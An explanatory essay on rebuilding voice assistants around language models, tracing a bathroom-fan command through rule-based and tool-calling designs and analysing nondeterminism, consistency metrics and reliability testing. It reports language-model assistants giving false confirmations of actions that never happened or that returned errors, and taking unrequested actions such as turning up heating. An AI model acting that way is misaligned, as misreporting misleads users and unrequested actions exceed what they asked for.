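# What is lost when rule-based command systems are rebuilt around language models

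## How a spoken command becomes an action, before and after language models

A voice assistant is a program that carries out spoken requests, such as setting a timer, playing a song or switching on a lamp. Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri are the best known, and some robots and cars take short commands in much the same way. For years these products were rule-based command systems, in which software matched each request to an entry in a fixed list of actions and ordinary program code carried out the action. Since 2025 Amazon and Google have been replacing this design with one built around a large language model, a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to produce more text, one small piece at a time. The model interprets the request and often also writes the instruction to the device.

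The new assistants understand far more ways of asking, but they may not be as dependable on the plain commands that the old ones already handled. Dependability has two easily confused measures, accuracy and consistency. Accuracy is the share of different requests that a system carries out correctly. Consistency is the chance that the same request, repeated in the same conditions, gets the same result. An assistant can become more accurate because it handles odd phrasings, yet become less consistent on a command that someone gives every morning.

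"Turn on the bathroom fan for 15 minutes" is a sentence of that sort.

### The fan command in a rule-based system

In *Just ASK*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2017) describe how the Alexa Skills Kit works, which outside developers use to add abilities ("skills") to Alexa. The kit is designed around intents and slots. An intent is the type of action the user wants, such as setting a timer, and a slot is a value the action needs, such as ten minutes. Kumar and colleagues compare them to a function call in a program, with the intent as the function and the slots as its parameters.

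Coucke, Saade and colleagues (2018), in *Snips Voice Platform*, give a similar account of an assistant from Snips, a Paris company, that ran entirely on a small device in the home. In a system of this type the fan command goes through roughly these stages (the intent name is an invented example):

| Stage | The fan command at this point | Kind of software |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Sound becomes the text "turn on the bathroom fan for 15 minutes" | Statistical |
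| Intent classification | The text matches the intent TurnOnForDuration | Fixed patterns, then statistical |
| Slot filling | Device: bathroom fan. Duration: 15 minutes, converted to 900 seconds | Fixed patterns, then statistical |
| Handler lookup | The code for TurnOnForDuration starts, with those two values | Fixed code |
| Device call | The fan receives "on", and 900 seconds later "off" | Fixed code |

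These assistants were only partly rule-based, because their speech recognition was statistical throughout. An acoustic model estimated which speech sounds the audio contained, and a second model, built from counts of how often words follow one another, turned those sounds into a likely sentence.

Snips and Alexa's skills both combined deterministic and statistical software to interpret a command. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input when the system is in the same state. Snips tried a deterministic parser first. It matched commands against text patterns generated from the developer's example sentences, with any listed room or colour allowed in its place, and it recognised all of those examples. If no pattern matched, a statistical parser scored the possible intents and then labelled the words that filled the slots. In Alexa's skills, the deterministic part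 guaranteed coverage of every sample sentence the developer supplied, and the statistical part handled the rest. *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024) similarly describes the old Alexa as a whole as a collection of small machine-learning models and thousands of hand-written rules.

The big assistants added a statistical step that sorted a request into a domain, such as weather or music, before they looked for an intent. *A Scalable Neural Shortlisting-Reranking Approach for Large-Scale Domain Classification* (2018) calls this approach well established, names Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri and Cortana as examples of such assistants, and tests its method on 1,500 domains. In *OneNet*, Kim, Lee and Stratos (2018) point out that errors propagate through such a chain. If the first step puts the fan command under music, no later step will find the fan.

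A statistical classifier of this kind typically scores each intent and picks the one with the highest score, so it gives the same text the same intent until engineers retrain it. Its mistakes also repeat, which gives people a chance to learn to work around them. Whatever the scores, it can only pick an intent on the list.

Fixed code handled everything after that point. Alexa sent the intent and slots as a structured message to the developer's web service, which acted on them and returned the words for Alexa to speak. *Examining user reviews of conversational systems* (2020) describes how messages for household devices passed through Amazon's server and then the device maker's server before reaching the device. Finding the right fan depends on a device registry, which lists the devices present, the operations each supports and the values each accepts. The spoken reply could still be wrong,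 for instance if the code reported success without waiting for the fan to respond, but a programmer could find the faulty line and fix it.

When a request matched nothing, the old Alexa said it could not help. This is a refusal, which here means either declining to act or asking a question when a request is impossible or unclear. In Automated's *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026), interviewer Brian Heater suggested to Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, that this response frustrated users but was also a kind of safety net. Rausch replied that an early principle of the new Alexa was "no dead ends".

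### The same command through a language model

Home Assistant, an open-source program for running household devices, offers both designs. According to its *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025), the program's own agent, Assist, works without AI and handles a predetermined list of mostly home-control commands, while language models also take open-ended questions. Home Assistant's developer documentation includes sample code for the language-model design, so the fan command can be traced through it.

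Speech recognition still comes first. The program then assembles an input for the model from the user's sentence, the conversation so far, written instructions, a description of each available tool and a list of the household devices that the owner has chosen to expose. One of Home Assistant's model integrations sets the input size to 8,192 tokens (word fragments) by default. Home Assistant recommends a larger value for homes with more devices because the device list takes up part of that space.

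The model can now write a tool call, which is a structured instruction that other software executes. For the fan, it might name a tool for turning things on and give "bathroom fan" as the argument. Home Assistant checks the arguments against a schema, a formal description of the values the tool accepts, runs the tool, and returns the result or an error message to the model, which then writes again. The sample code allows up to ten of these rounds and stops as soon as no tool result is waiting for a response. The model's last text becomes the spoken reply.

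Much of the old machinery is still in place below the tool call. When Google brought its Gemini models to household speakers, it told device makers in a developer post, also titled *Gemini for Home*, that conversational control required no additional work from them, but urged them to start testing their existing integrations at once.

The 15-minute duration can be lost here in a way that the old pipeline did not allow. If the turn-on tool doesn't accept a duration, the model has to make another call to schedule the switch-off. In the rule-based version, a programmer specified how to do this once, when writing the handler.

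The reply also no longer depends on the action. If the model writes "The bathroom fan is on for 15 minutes" without making a tool call, the sample code ends the loop and the speaker reads the sentence aloud. The user hears a false confirmation, which is a report of an action that never happened.

Some of what used to be code is now written as prose instructions to the model. A copy of Home Assistant's source on sudo.is includes this one: "When controlling Home Assistant always call the intent tools." A model will usually comply, but the instruction does not guarantee it. Amazon's examples for developers also rely on prose instructions. *New developer tools to build LLM-powered experiences with Alexa* (Yoshitake, 2023) shows a restaurant-booking tool whose description includes the words "confirm with the user before reserving". In the 2017 kit, a developer could declare that confirmation as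 a dialogue step, and Alexa's dialogue software would ask the question.

### Choosing, composing and planning

How much this matters depends on how much of the action the model writes. Yoshitake's post, which accompanied Amazon's first preview of a language-model Alexa in September 2023, illustrates three different roles for the model.

One way is for the model to choose from a fixed list. The maker of a robot vacuum cleaner declares the supported actions (clean, mop, dock), the rooms, and the states start, stop, pause and resume. A user says "Alexa, the floor is dirty", the model infers "vacuum" and "start", and the device receives an identifier that its maker defined. The model may pick the wrong entry, but that is the worst that can happen as long as software rejects anything off the list. The model does nearly the same job as the old intent classifier, but handles ordinary speech much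 better.

Composing a call gives the model more freedom. In Yoshitake's example, a user asks for the lights to look "like a misty forest". The developer has fixed the fields (three colours and an energy level), and the model supplies their values. Previously, Yoshitake notes, customers could only select from predefined options. The wider choice is an obvious gain, but nobody can have tested every combination beforehand.

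Planning means producing several calls in order, where later calls may depend on the results of earlier ones. Yoshitake describes Alexa breaking a complex task into smaller steps and making calls until the task is complete. A plan can be wrong because a step is missing, even if every call in it is valid.

The fan command can fall under any of these, depending on what the registry offers. If "on for 15 minutes" is a ready-made option, the model chooses. If the duration can be any number, the model composes. If on and off are separate operations, the model has to plan, and the fan stays on if the plan omits the "off".

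Leaving a fan running does little harm. The same omission is worse for a consequential action, meaning one that causes harm or loss that is hard to undo if it is done wrongly or not done at all. For example, a plan might include unlocking the front door for a delivery but not locking it again. The loosest arrangement is free-form judgement, where the model decides on and composes an action with no fixed list of choices and no independent check.

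### Amazon's account of the problem

Amazon described the architecture of Alexa+, the rebuilt Alexa, on the day it announced the product in February 2025. It acknowledged that language models have no native support for APIs, the interfaces through which one program operates another. It therefore built a layer that connects the models to tens of thousands of services and devices and lets them make several API calls in sequence. In the launch announcement, Amazon (2025) calls the building blocks "experts", which are groups of systems, APIs and instructions that each handle one type of task. A routing system picks a model for each request, weighing accuracy against speed. By June 2026, Rausch was describing more than 70 models behind Alexa and a change from "a rules-based system" to "a non-deterministic system".

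In its account of the architecture, Amazon acknowledges that language models "often give different answers to the same questions" and sometimes make things up. It says this can be acceptable in a chat, "but not when you're controlling devices in your home". As a remedy, Amazon describes grounding, which means tying the model's output to reliable information, but presents it as a technique for answering customers' questions. The account offers no separate remedy for device control, so readers can't tell from it how well Amazon solved the problem.

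Amazon's engineers had run into this problem earlier. A former machine-learning scientist on Alexa told Goldman in 2024 that the models' API calls were "not consistent enough", which made it hard to build a product around many different devices. A former manager thought Amazon would have to run the old and new systems side by side, at least for a time, but the leadership did not want to consider this. Amazon called the former research scientists' details dated, and newer models have since replaced the ones they worked with.

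### Why the companies changed anyway

Older systems relied on people to get the phrasing right. All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), from the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, describes how developers maintained long lists of anticipated phrases while users memorised set forms for addressing each skill. Amazon (2023) conceded that smart-home customers still had to remember particular phrases and device names and make multiple requests. With a language model, a developer describes what the service can do, and the model handles the wording.

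Users could now also ask for several things at once. Google's October 2025 launch post, *Gemini for Home*, gives the example of a single sentence that turns on every light except the kitchen's and locks the front door. In another example, a user asks for a timer for boiling an egg without knowing how long that takes, and Gemini fills in the time. In the older systems' terms, the time is a slot value that the user never spoke. Amazon often gives examples that chain different services, such as Alexa+ booking a lunch table and then texting the plan to a friend.

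People seem to like Alexa+. Rausch said that among customers who already had many connected devices, smart-home use was up 50% at the end of the first month with it, and attributed the increase to other members of the household who could now speak naturally. This is the company's own figure, and a count of use may well include second attempts at commands that failed the first time, so it is better evidence of appeal than of reliability.

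The changeover has taken longer than a single product launch:

- 26 February 2025: Amazon announces Alexa+.
- 31 March 2025: early access opens to a small number of customers, according to GeekWire.
- 20 August 2025: Google confirms that Gemini will replace Assistant on its speakers and displays, as reported in Droid Life's *Gemini Coming to Replace Google Assistant on Google Home Devices* (2025).
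- 28 October 2025: Google starts early access to the new voice assistant for some users in the United States.
- 21 July 2026: Amazon's updated announcement lists Alexa+ as available to all customers in the United States and Canada, with early access in eight other countries.
- 4 September 2026: the shutdown date for Assistant on Android phones and watches, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals final shutdown date for Google Assistant on Android*.
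- 2 August 2027: the date on which Google plans to retire Assistant on home devices, as Schenck (2026), in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*, reported on 20 November 2026.

In late November 2026, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* that Google had finished rolling out quicker responses to common commands in Gemini for Home, which was still in early access. Households that prefer the old assistant can keep it until August, but a home that switches to Gemini cannot switch back, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*.

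## Why a language model can answer the same command differently

In December 2025, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, explained to The Verge why rebuilt assistants fumble commands that the old ones handled (*How AI broke the smart home in 2025*, reposted by Digitpatrox, 2025). He calls the old assistants "template matchers" because they look for a keyword and then expect one to three more words. After "play radio", for example, they wait for a station. He says language models add randomness and sometimes "overthink" plain requests, and they also have to write calls to other programs in exactly the right syntax. All of this happens, but Riedl's account leaves out several other causes, and randomness explains less than one might expect.

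### Drawing each token at random

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature. Raising the temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the tokens. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

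Suppose someone asks for the bathroom fan for 15 minutes and only three tokens are in the running when the model starts to respond. One begins a call that turns on the fan, another begins a call that merely sets a timer, and another begins a question to the user. With invented scores of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | Turn on the fan (score 4) | Only set a timer (score 2) | Ask a question (score 1) |
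|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

At temperature 1, the fan fails to come on about one morning in six. At 0.5, it fails about one in fifty. The gap between the scores matters even more. If the fan call scored 12 instead of 4, the model would pick another option only about once in 16,000 draws at temperature 1. Sampling therefore causes most of its errors where options have similar scores, and a good model should score the fan call well above the alternatives.

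A single different token can change everything after it, because the model computes its next scores from the text so far. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate this with a customer-support program. Two runs begin identically until one token differs, and then one run looks up the order while the other escalates the complaint. Hydari and Iqbal add that an algorithm generates the random draws that select tokens, so runs with the same starting number (the seed) and exactly the same calculations produce the same output.

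*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much tool calls vary when a model repeats a task. Six models released in 2024 and 2025 each carried out 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, ten times at temperature 1. The tools were simulations that always gave the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical across runs, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments scored 0.69.

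Most differences in arguments were harmless, such as "Alice" instead of "alice" in a search that ignores capitals, and they did not predict failure. Differences in the choice of tools did predict failure. When the sequence of tools scored at least 0.90 for consistency, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it scored lower.

Developers who rent their models are losing the obvious remedy for varying answers, which is to set the temperature to zero. Software usually treats that setting as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time. Google now ignores the temperature setting in Gemini 3.6 Flash and plans to return an error for it in future models. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores it too, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. According to DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), setting a temperature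 causes no error but has no effect.

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* had already advised against temperature values below 1.0, because they could cause looping or worse performance. For more deterministic output, Google now recommends writing explicit rules into the model's instructions, which again relies on the model to follow prose. A company that runs its own model can still choose how to sample, so these limits need not apply inside Alexa+ or Gemini for Home.

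Temperature also does not change which token scores highest. If "only set a timer" had the top score, a lower temperature would make the model choose that wrong action more consistently. *LLM4Trust* (2026) tested several models at a range of temperatures and found no clear correlation between temperature and accuracy.

### What still varies at temperature zero

A hosted model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of this variation to the way servers group requests. The company gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and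 8 gave it as "New York City".

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different totals when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

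A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and it splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The fan command is batched with a different number of requests each morning, so its token scores can shift very slightly. The shift matters only if two tokens have nearly equal scores.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving models, soon offered the fix as an option.

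Slower performance has held back the fix. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism cut a server's output by more than half, and *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74%. But *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) achieved the same guarantee with only 4% to 17% more time per token. The slowdown is now a much weaker reason to leave this source of variation in place.

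Xin and colleagues also found that changing only the load on an ordinary server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. Worked solutions are much longer than a tool call, though. The Feynman answers first differed at the 103rd token, and a call to switch on a fan might need only 30 tokens. Batching should therefore rarely affect a short, clear command unless the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it acts.

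Servers also save their calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when the next prompt starts the same way, as an assistant's instructions and device list often do. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of this reuse by sending requests one at a time, at temperature zero, in 80 multi-step tool-use episodes. With reuse switched off, every token repeated exactly. With it on, a small Qwen model's output differed from the recalculated version in 37.4% of episodes when its weights were stored as 16-bit numbers, and in 82.5% when they were stored as 4-bit numbers. Most people who run a model on their own machine use such compressed weights, so the 4-bit result is relevant to homes that run their assistant locally. The episodes took about ten requests each, so the rate for a single command would be lower.

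Answers can vary without lowering overall accuracy. *Same Request, Different Answer* found no detectable net change in accuracy on mathematics questions, because some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of the same 1,540 questions at temperature zero, in which overall accuracy stayed between 77.9% and 78.7%. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic inference, cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero. Even when average accuracy is stable, a command that someone gives every morning may work one day and fail the next.

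### The same words in a different input

A model computes its scores from its entire input, and the spoken sentence is a small part of that. On Monday, the fan command might open a new conversation. On Tuesday, it might follow a complaint about the fan's noise, and the device list might now include a "bathroom fan heater". Even a deterministic model may respond differently to the same words because the rest of the input has changed.

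Rule-based systems also depend on their state, since they look up the fan in the registry, but a programmer chose which parts of that state could affect the outcome. With a language model, any line of the input can affect it, including instructions that the user never sees and the company can edit at any time.

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) also describes how a long conversation can push earlier text out of the space available to the model. No error message appears, and the behaviour looks random to the user.

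Small changes in wording add further variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared exact repeats with slightly altered inputs at temperature zero. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the share of distinct outputs rose from about 24% with exact repeats to 57% with altered inputs. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about 9% to 27%. These figures include any difference in the text, so they overstate how often an action would change. Still, people rarely phrase a command the same way every day, and speech recognition adds more variation, as it did in the old systems.

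Companies also replace the model, usually without telling the household. Vinay notes that a new version can break behaviour that used to be stable. Even developers may get no warning of a change. If a developer had set the temperature to zero and then moved to Gemini 3.6 Flash, the setting would stop working without an error message.

Alexa+ chooses among more than 70 models, so the same request can reach different models on the same day. The Verge's article, as reposted by Digitpatrox, attributes some of the inconsistency to Amazon's and Google's use of multiple models.

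### More to write, and more to read into a request

The old pipeline needed only an intent and two slot values for the fan command, while a model that composes the call has to supply the tool's name, the argument names, their values and the punctuation.

Suppose the tool expects a duration in seconds. For 15 minutes, the model might write 900, 15, or "15 minutes". A check that the value is a number will reject "15 minutes" but accept 15, and the fan will stop after 15 seconds.

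Riedl conjectured that composing calls is difficult for a language model, and there is evidence for it. Vinay lists invented function names and invalid arguments among the known failures of these systems, and Google points developers to workarounds for a malformed-function-call error. Yagubyan had to drop Claude Haiku 3.5 from the comparison because more than 15% of its tool-call responses were malformed. Restricting what the model can write prevents most malformed calls, but it would not prevent a well-formed call that is wrong, such as the one that runs the fan for 15 seconds.

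Longer calls are also more likely to contain an error. If a call takes 30 tokens and each one comes out as intended 99.9% of the time, about 3% of calls will contain at least one unintended token. Many of those differences will be harmless.

"Overthinking" is harder to define. A keyword system cannot infer why someone wants the fan on. A language model can infer that the person is taking a shower and that the bathroom is cold, and turn up the heating as well. The same ability lets Alexa+ adjust both the lights and the thermostat when someone says "I want it dimmer in here and warmer", as The Verge's writer found.

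Model developers evidently recognise the tendency. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* advertises reduced "action bias", meaning the model makes fewer unrequested edits when a task calls only for a diagnosis. Google also warns that the model may add exploratory steps to simple work. Both remarks are mainly about programming, so they don't show how often a home assistant does more than it was asked.

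Vague requests make the inconsistency worse. In Yagubyan's experiment, the consistency of arguments fell from 0.72 on well-specified tasks to 0.52 on deliberately ambiguous ones. According to Vinay, models tend to guess what an unclear prompt means instead of asking for clarification, and then base later steps on that guess. Amazon's principle of "no dead ends" may also lead Alexa+ to guess, since it discourages the assistant from declining.

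### Why a reply can confirm something that did not happen

In a rule-based system, the sentence "The fan is on" is written into the program, usually at a point reached only after the device call. A language model generates the sentence as it does any other text. Acknowledgements often follow requests in ordinary writing, so the model can assign a high probability to a confirmation whether or not a device has responded.

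A language model can give a false confirmation even when it makes the tool call. It may receive an error and confirm anyway, because the error is only more text in its input and nothing forces the reply to agree with it. Or the tool may report success because the manufacturer's server accepted the message, although the fan never received it. Fixed code could pass on that false report too, but it would ignore an error only if a programmer had written it that way.

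Users of Wear OS, Google's watch software, have run into false confirmations, and the reply itself gives little sign that it is false. Language models rarely express uncertainty, as Vinay observes, and they present wrong statements with the same authority as right ones. A change in phrasing doesn't reliably signal an error either, since fewer than 5% of final replies in Yagubyan's experiment matched word for word, and the wording varied even when the models had used the same tools in the same order.

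### How much randomness explains

In the Verge article in which Riedl appears, the writer could not get a coffee routine to run reliably after upgrading to Alexa+, and the assistant gave a different excuse almost every time. A single constant fault could lie behind all of these excuses, such as a routine that did not carry over properly or a bad connection to the manufacturer's server, so their variety does not show that the failures were random.

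Integration faults are the main alternative to Riedl's explanation. Vinay describes how outside services fail, change their data formats or reject requests that come too fast, and how people then blame the model. Amazon introduced the language models together with a new layer that connects them to services and devices, so either the models or the layer could have caused a failure that began with the upgrade.

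A good log would help separate these causes. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording the full input, the model's output, the tool call and the tool's result. If the same correct call goes out every morning and no coffee appears, the fault is outside the model. If the call changes while the full input and the model stay the same, the likely cause is sampling or the server's arithmetic.

Riedl's contrast also makes the old assistants sound more mechanical than they were, since they used statistical classifiers. Those classifiers chose the option with the top score. A language model at temperature zero does the same, but it chooses repeatedly, and its choices can add up to almost any text. Dhruv Jain, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan whom The Verge also interviewed, called the older technology "100 percent accurate", which overstates the reliability of assistants that depended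 on people using the right device names.

Riedl said that engineers who wanted a machine with no randomness could "tamp it all down", but the assistant would be less conversational. Removing the randomness would not remove the errors. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a design fault in an unchanging, deterministic program appears every time the same input and state recur. A deterministic model that confused minutes with seconds would turn the fan off after 15 seconds every morning.

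Such a model could also handle "turn on the bathroom fan for 15 minutes" perfectly and fail every time on "put the bathroom fan on for 15 minutes". Zhao notes that a model can behave differently when the same task is reworded. The assistant would seem unpredictable to someone who used both phrasings without thinking about it. Developers could find many such gaps in an old assistant by reading its list of patterns. A language model has no such list, so they have to test different phrasings.

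## How rare a failure must be, and how much testing shows it

A household that gives its assistant 20 commands a day gives 7,300 a year, so even a small failure rate becomes noticeable. The last column of this table assumes that failures are independent.

| Success rate | One failure every | Failures a year | Chance of a week without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | day | 365 | 0.08% |
| 99% | 5 days | 73 | 24% |
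| 99.9% | 50 days | 7 | 87% |
| 99.99% | 500 days | fewer than 1 | 99% |

A light switch that works 95% of the time fails about once in 20 uses, which could mean every day. Few people would accept that, even though 95% would look like a good score on many AI tests. The acceptable failure rate also depends on the harm a failure causes, since a door that stays unlocked matters more than a lamp that stays off.

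The same rates produce far more failures across all of a company's customers. At a press event on 28 October 2026, an Amazon manager said that Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions in Japan over the past year, according to the Japanese news report *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). Early access to Alexa+ opened there the next day, so the old system carried out nearly all of those actions. If Alexa+ handled the same number of actions with a 99.9% success rate, it would fail about 7,000 times a day in Japan. A fault that affected one action in a million would still occur about 2,600 times a year, but an engineer testing by hand would probably never see it.

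### Ten steps, or ten mornings

The chance of failure grows when one request needs several actions. Suppose a bedtime request locks the door, lowers the heating and turns off eight lamps. If each action works 95% of the time, the probability that all ten work is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. The real figure may be higher, because a model can sometimes retry after an error message, and because failures with a shared cause, such as a dead router, tend to occur together.

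The sum is the same for one command on ten mornings. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. It differs from the older pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a tester runs each task n times and c of those runs succeed, the estimate is:

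$$\text{pass\^{}}k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose k of the successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose k of all the runs. If the fan command works in 8 of 10 runs, pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Its pass@3 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any three must include a success.

Yao and colleagues tested agents (language models that use tools over several steps) on simulated customer service. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try but only about 25% eight times in a row. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have completed only 2% of them eight times in a row. So the model must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and rarely on others, which the 61% average does not show.

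Newer work uses the same measure. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, 20 times each and checked the resulting records with software. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked models 544 elementary questions six times each, without tools. More than half of the questions were about pictures. *Policy as Code* (2026) reports that CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, credits a task only if all three trials pass.

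| Test | Model | One try | Every try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks (Li and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 tries) |
| Business tasks (Li and colleagues) | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 tries) |
| Elementary questions (Kelly and colleagues) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% (4 tries) |
| Elementary questions (Kelly and colleagues) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% (4 tries) |

"Turn on the fan" is probably closer in difficulty to the elementary questions, though, like the business tasks, it needs a tool call. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that earlier models sometimes got wrong, so models would score higher on an ordinary mix of easy questions.

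### Two assistants with the same accuracy

Two assistants can have the same 95% accuracy on a household's 20 regular commands but different pass^10 scores. Assistant A, which always fails on the fan command and never on the other 19, has a pass^10 of 95%. Assistant B, which fails on any command 5% of the time, at random, has a pass^10 of 60%.

People living with A soon learn that the fan command doesn't work, and they use the wall switch or find another phrase. An engineer can reproduce the failure on the first try, correct it, and confirm that the correction works. With B, there is no command to avoid, so people have to check every time. An engineer who replays a failed command will usually see it succeed, and needs 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a fixed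 set of failures allows targeted debugging and suitable safeguards, which aren't possible when the set changes with every run.

B's one advantage is that repeating a command usually works. Someone who can't reach the wall switch may well prefer B to an assistant that never turns on the fan. But a person repeats a command only after noticing that it failed, and a false confirmation hides the failure. Repeating can also do damage if the first attempt partly worked, for instance by placing an order twice. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) likewise points out that agents whose actions have side effects can't retry without consequences. The models it tested were within 7 percentage points of each other when one success in five attempts was enough, but 44 points apart when all five had to succeed.

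Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, score consistency separately from accuracy. A task that succeeds in a share $p$ of runs scores $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Assistant A scores 1 on every command, and B scores 0.81.

They ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and outcomes still varied. Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose but consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The tasks, which included web research and airline customer service, were harder than household commands, though. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest.

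On simple questions, the best model now looks much more like Assistant A. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9% of Kelly and colleagues' questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly all four times, so nearly all of its failures repeat. This consistency is not yet typical. The study's strictest score counts a group of four similar questions only if the model answers all four correctly on all four tries. Averaged over 18 models, about half of the shortfall on that score came from questions the model never got right and half from answers that changed between runs.

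A more consistent model can also be the less capable one. On the programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. A programmer who can check several attempts might choose Claude, but a household normally wants the first attempt to work.

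### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a tester gives an assistant n commands and none fails. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%, 3,000 to show one below 0.1%, and 30,000 to show one below 1 in 10,000. A household giving 20 commands a day would need just over four years to reach 30,000.

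The assistant is likely to pass only if it is far better than the target. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, it would get through 30,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, it would need a rate of about 1 in 285,000. An assistant that fails once can still pass, but it needs about 47,000 trials in total instead of 30,000.

Twenty repeats, as in Li and colleagues' test, can expose an unreliable agent but can't show that a command is dependable. A task that succeeds all 20 times could still fail about one time in seven. Repairs to intermittent faults are hard to confirm for the same reason. If a command fails once in 1,000 tries, an engineer needs about 3,000 replays without a failure to show that a correction made any difference.

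The formula also depends on the trials being independent and typical of real use. Zhao warns that 2,000 related observations can provide far less information than 2,000 independent ones. Running a fully deterministic program 30,000 times on the same sentence in the same state amounts to one trial. Zhao also distinguishes tests meant to find faults, which rightly favour odd and difficult requests, from tests meant to estimate how often users will see a failure. The latter must use requests in the proportions in which people make them, because a household that mostly sets timers may have a very different failure rate from one that runs long routines.

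### What testing could not show in 1993

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how far testing can go for much stricter targets. Civil aircraft had a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if an observer starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the probability that it survives a further time t is:

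$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A program that has run for 200 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 200 without one. To show an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, testers would have to run it for a billion hours without seeing one, which is about 114,000 years. Stronger claims are possible only if the observer already has good reasons to trust the program, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development method could provide enough such reasons.

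Finding and correcting faults also improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In data from one command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units. The program became less than four times as reliable after nearly twelve times as much testing, because testers first find the faults that show up most often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

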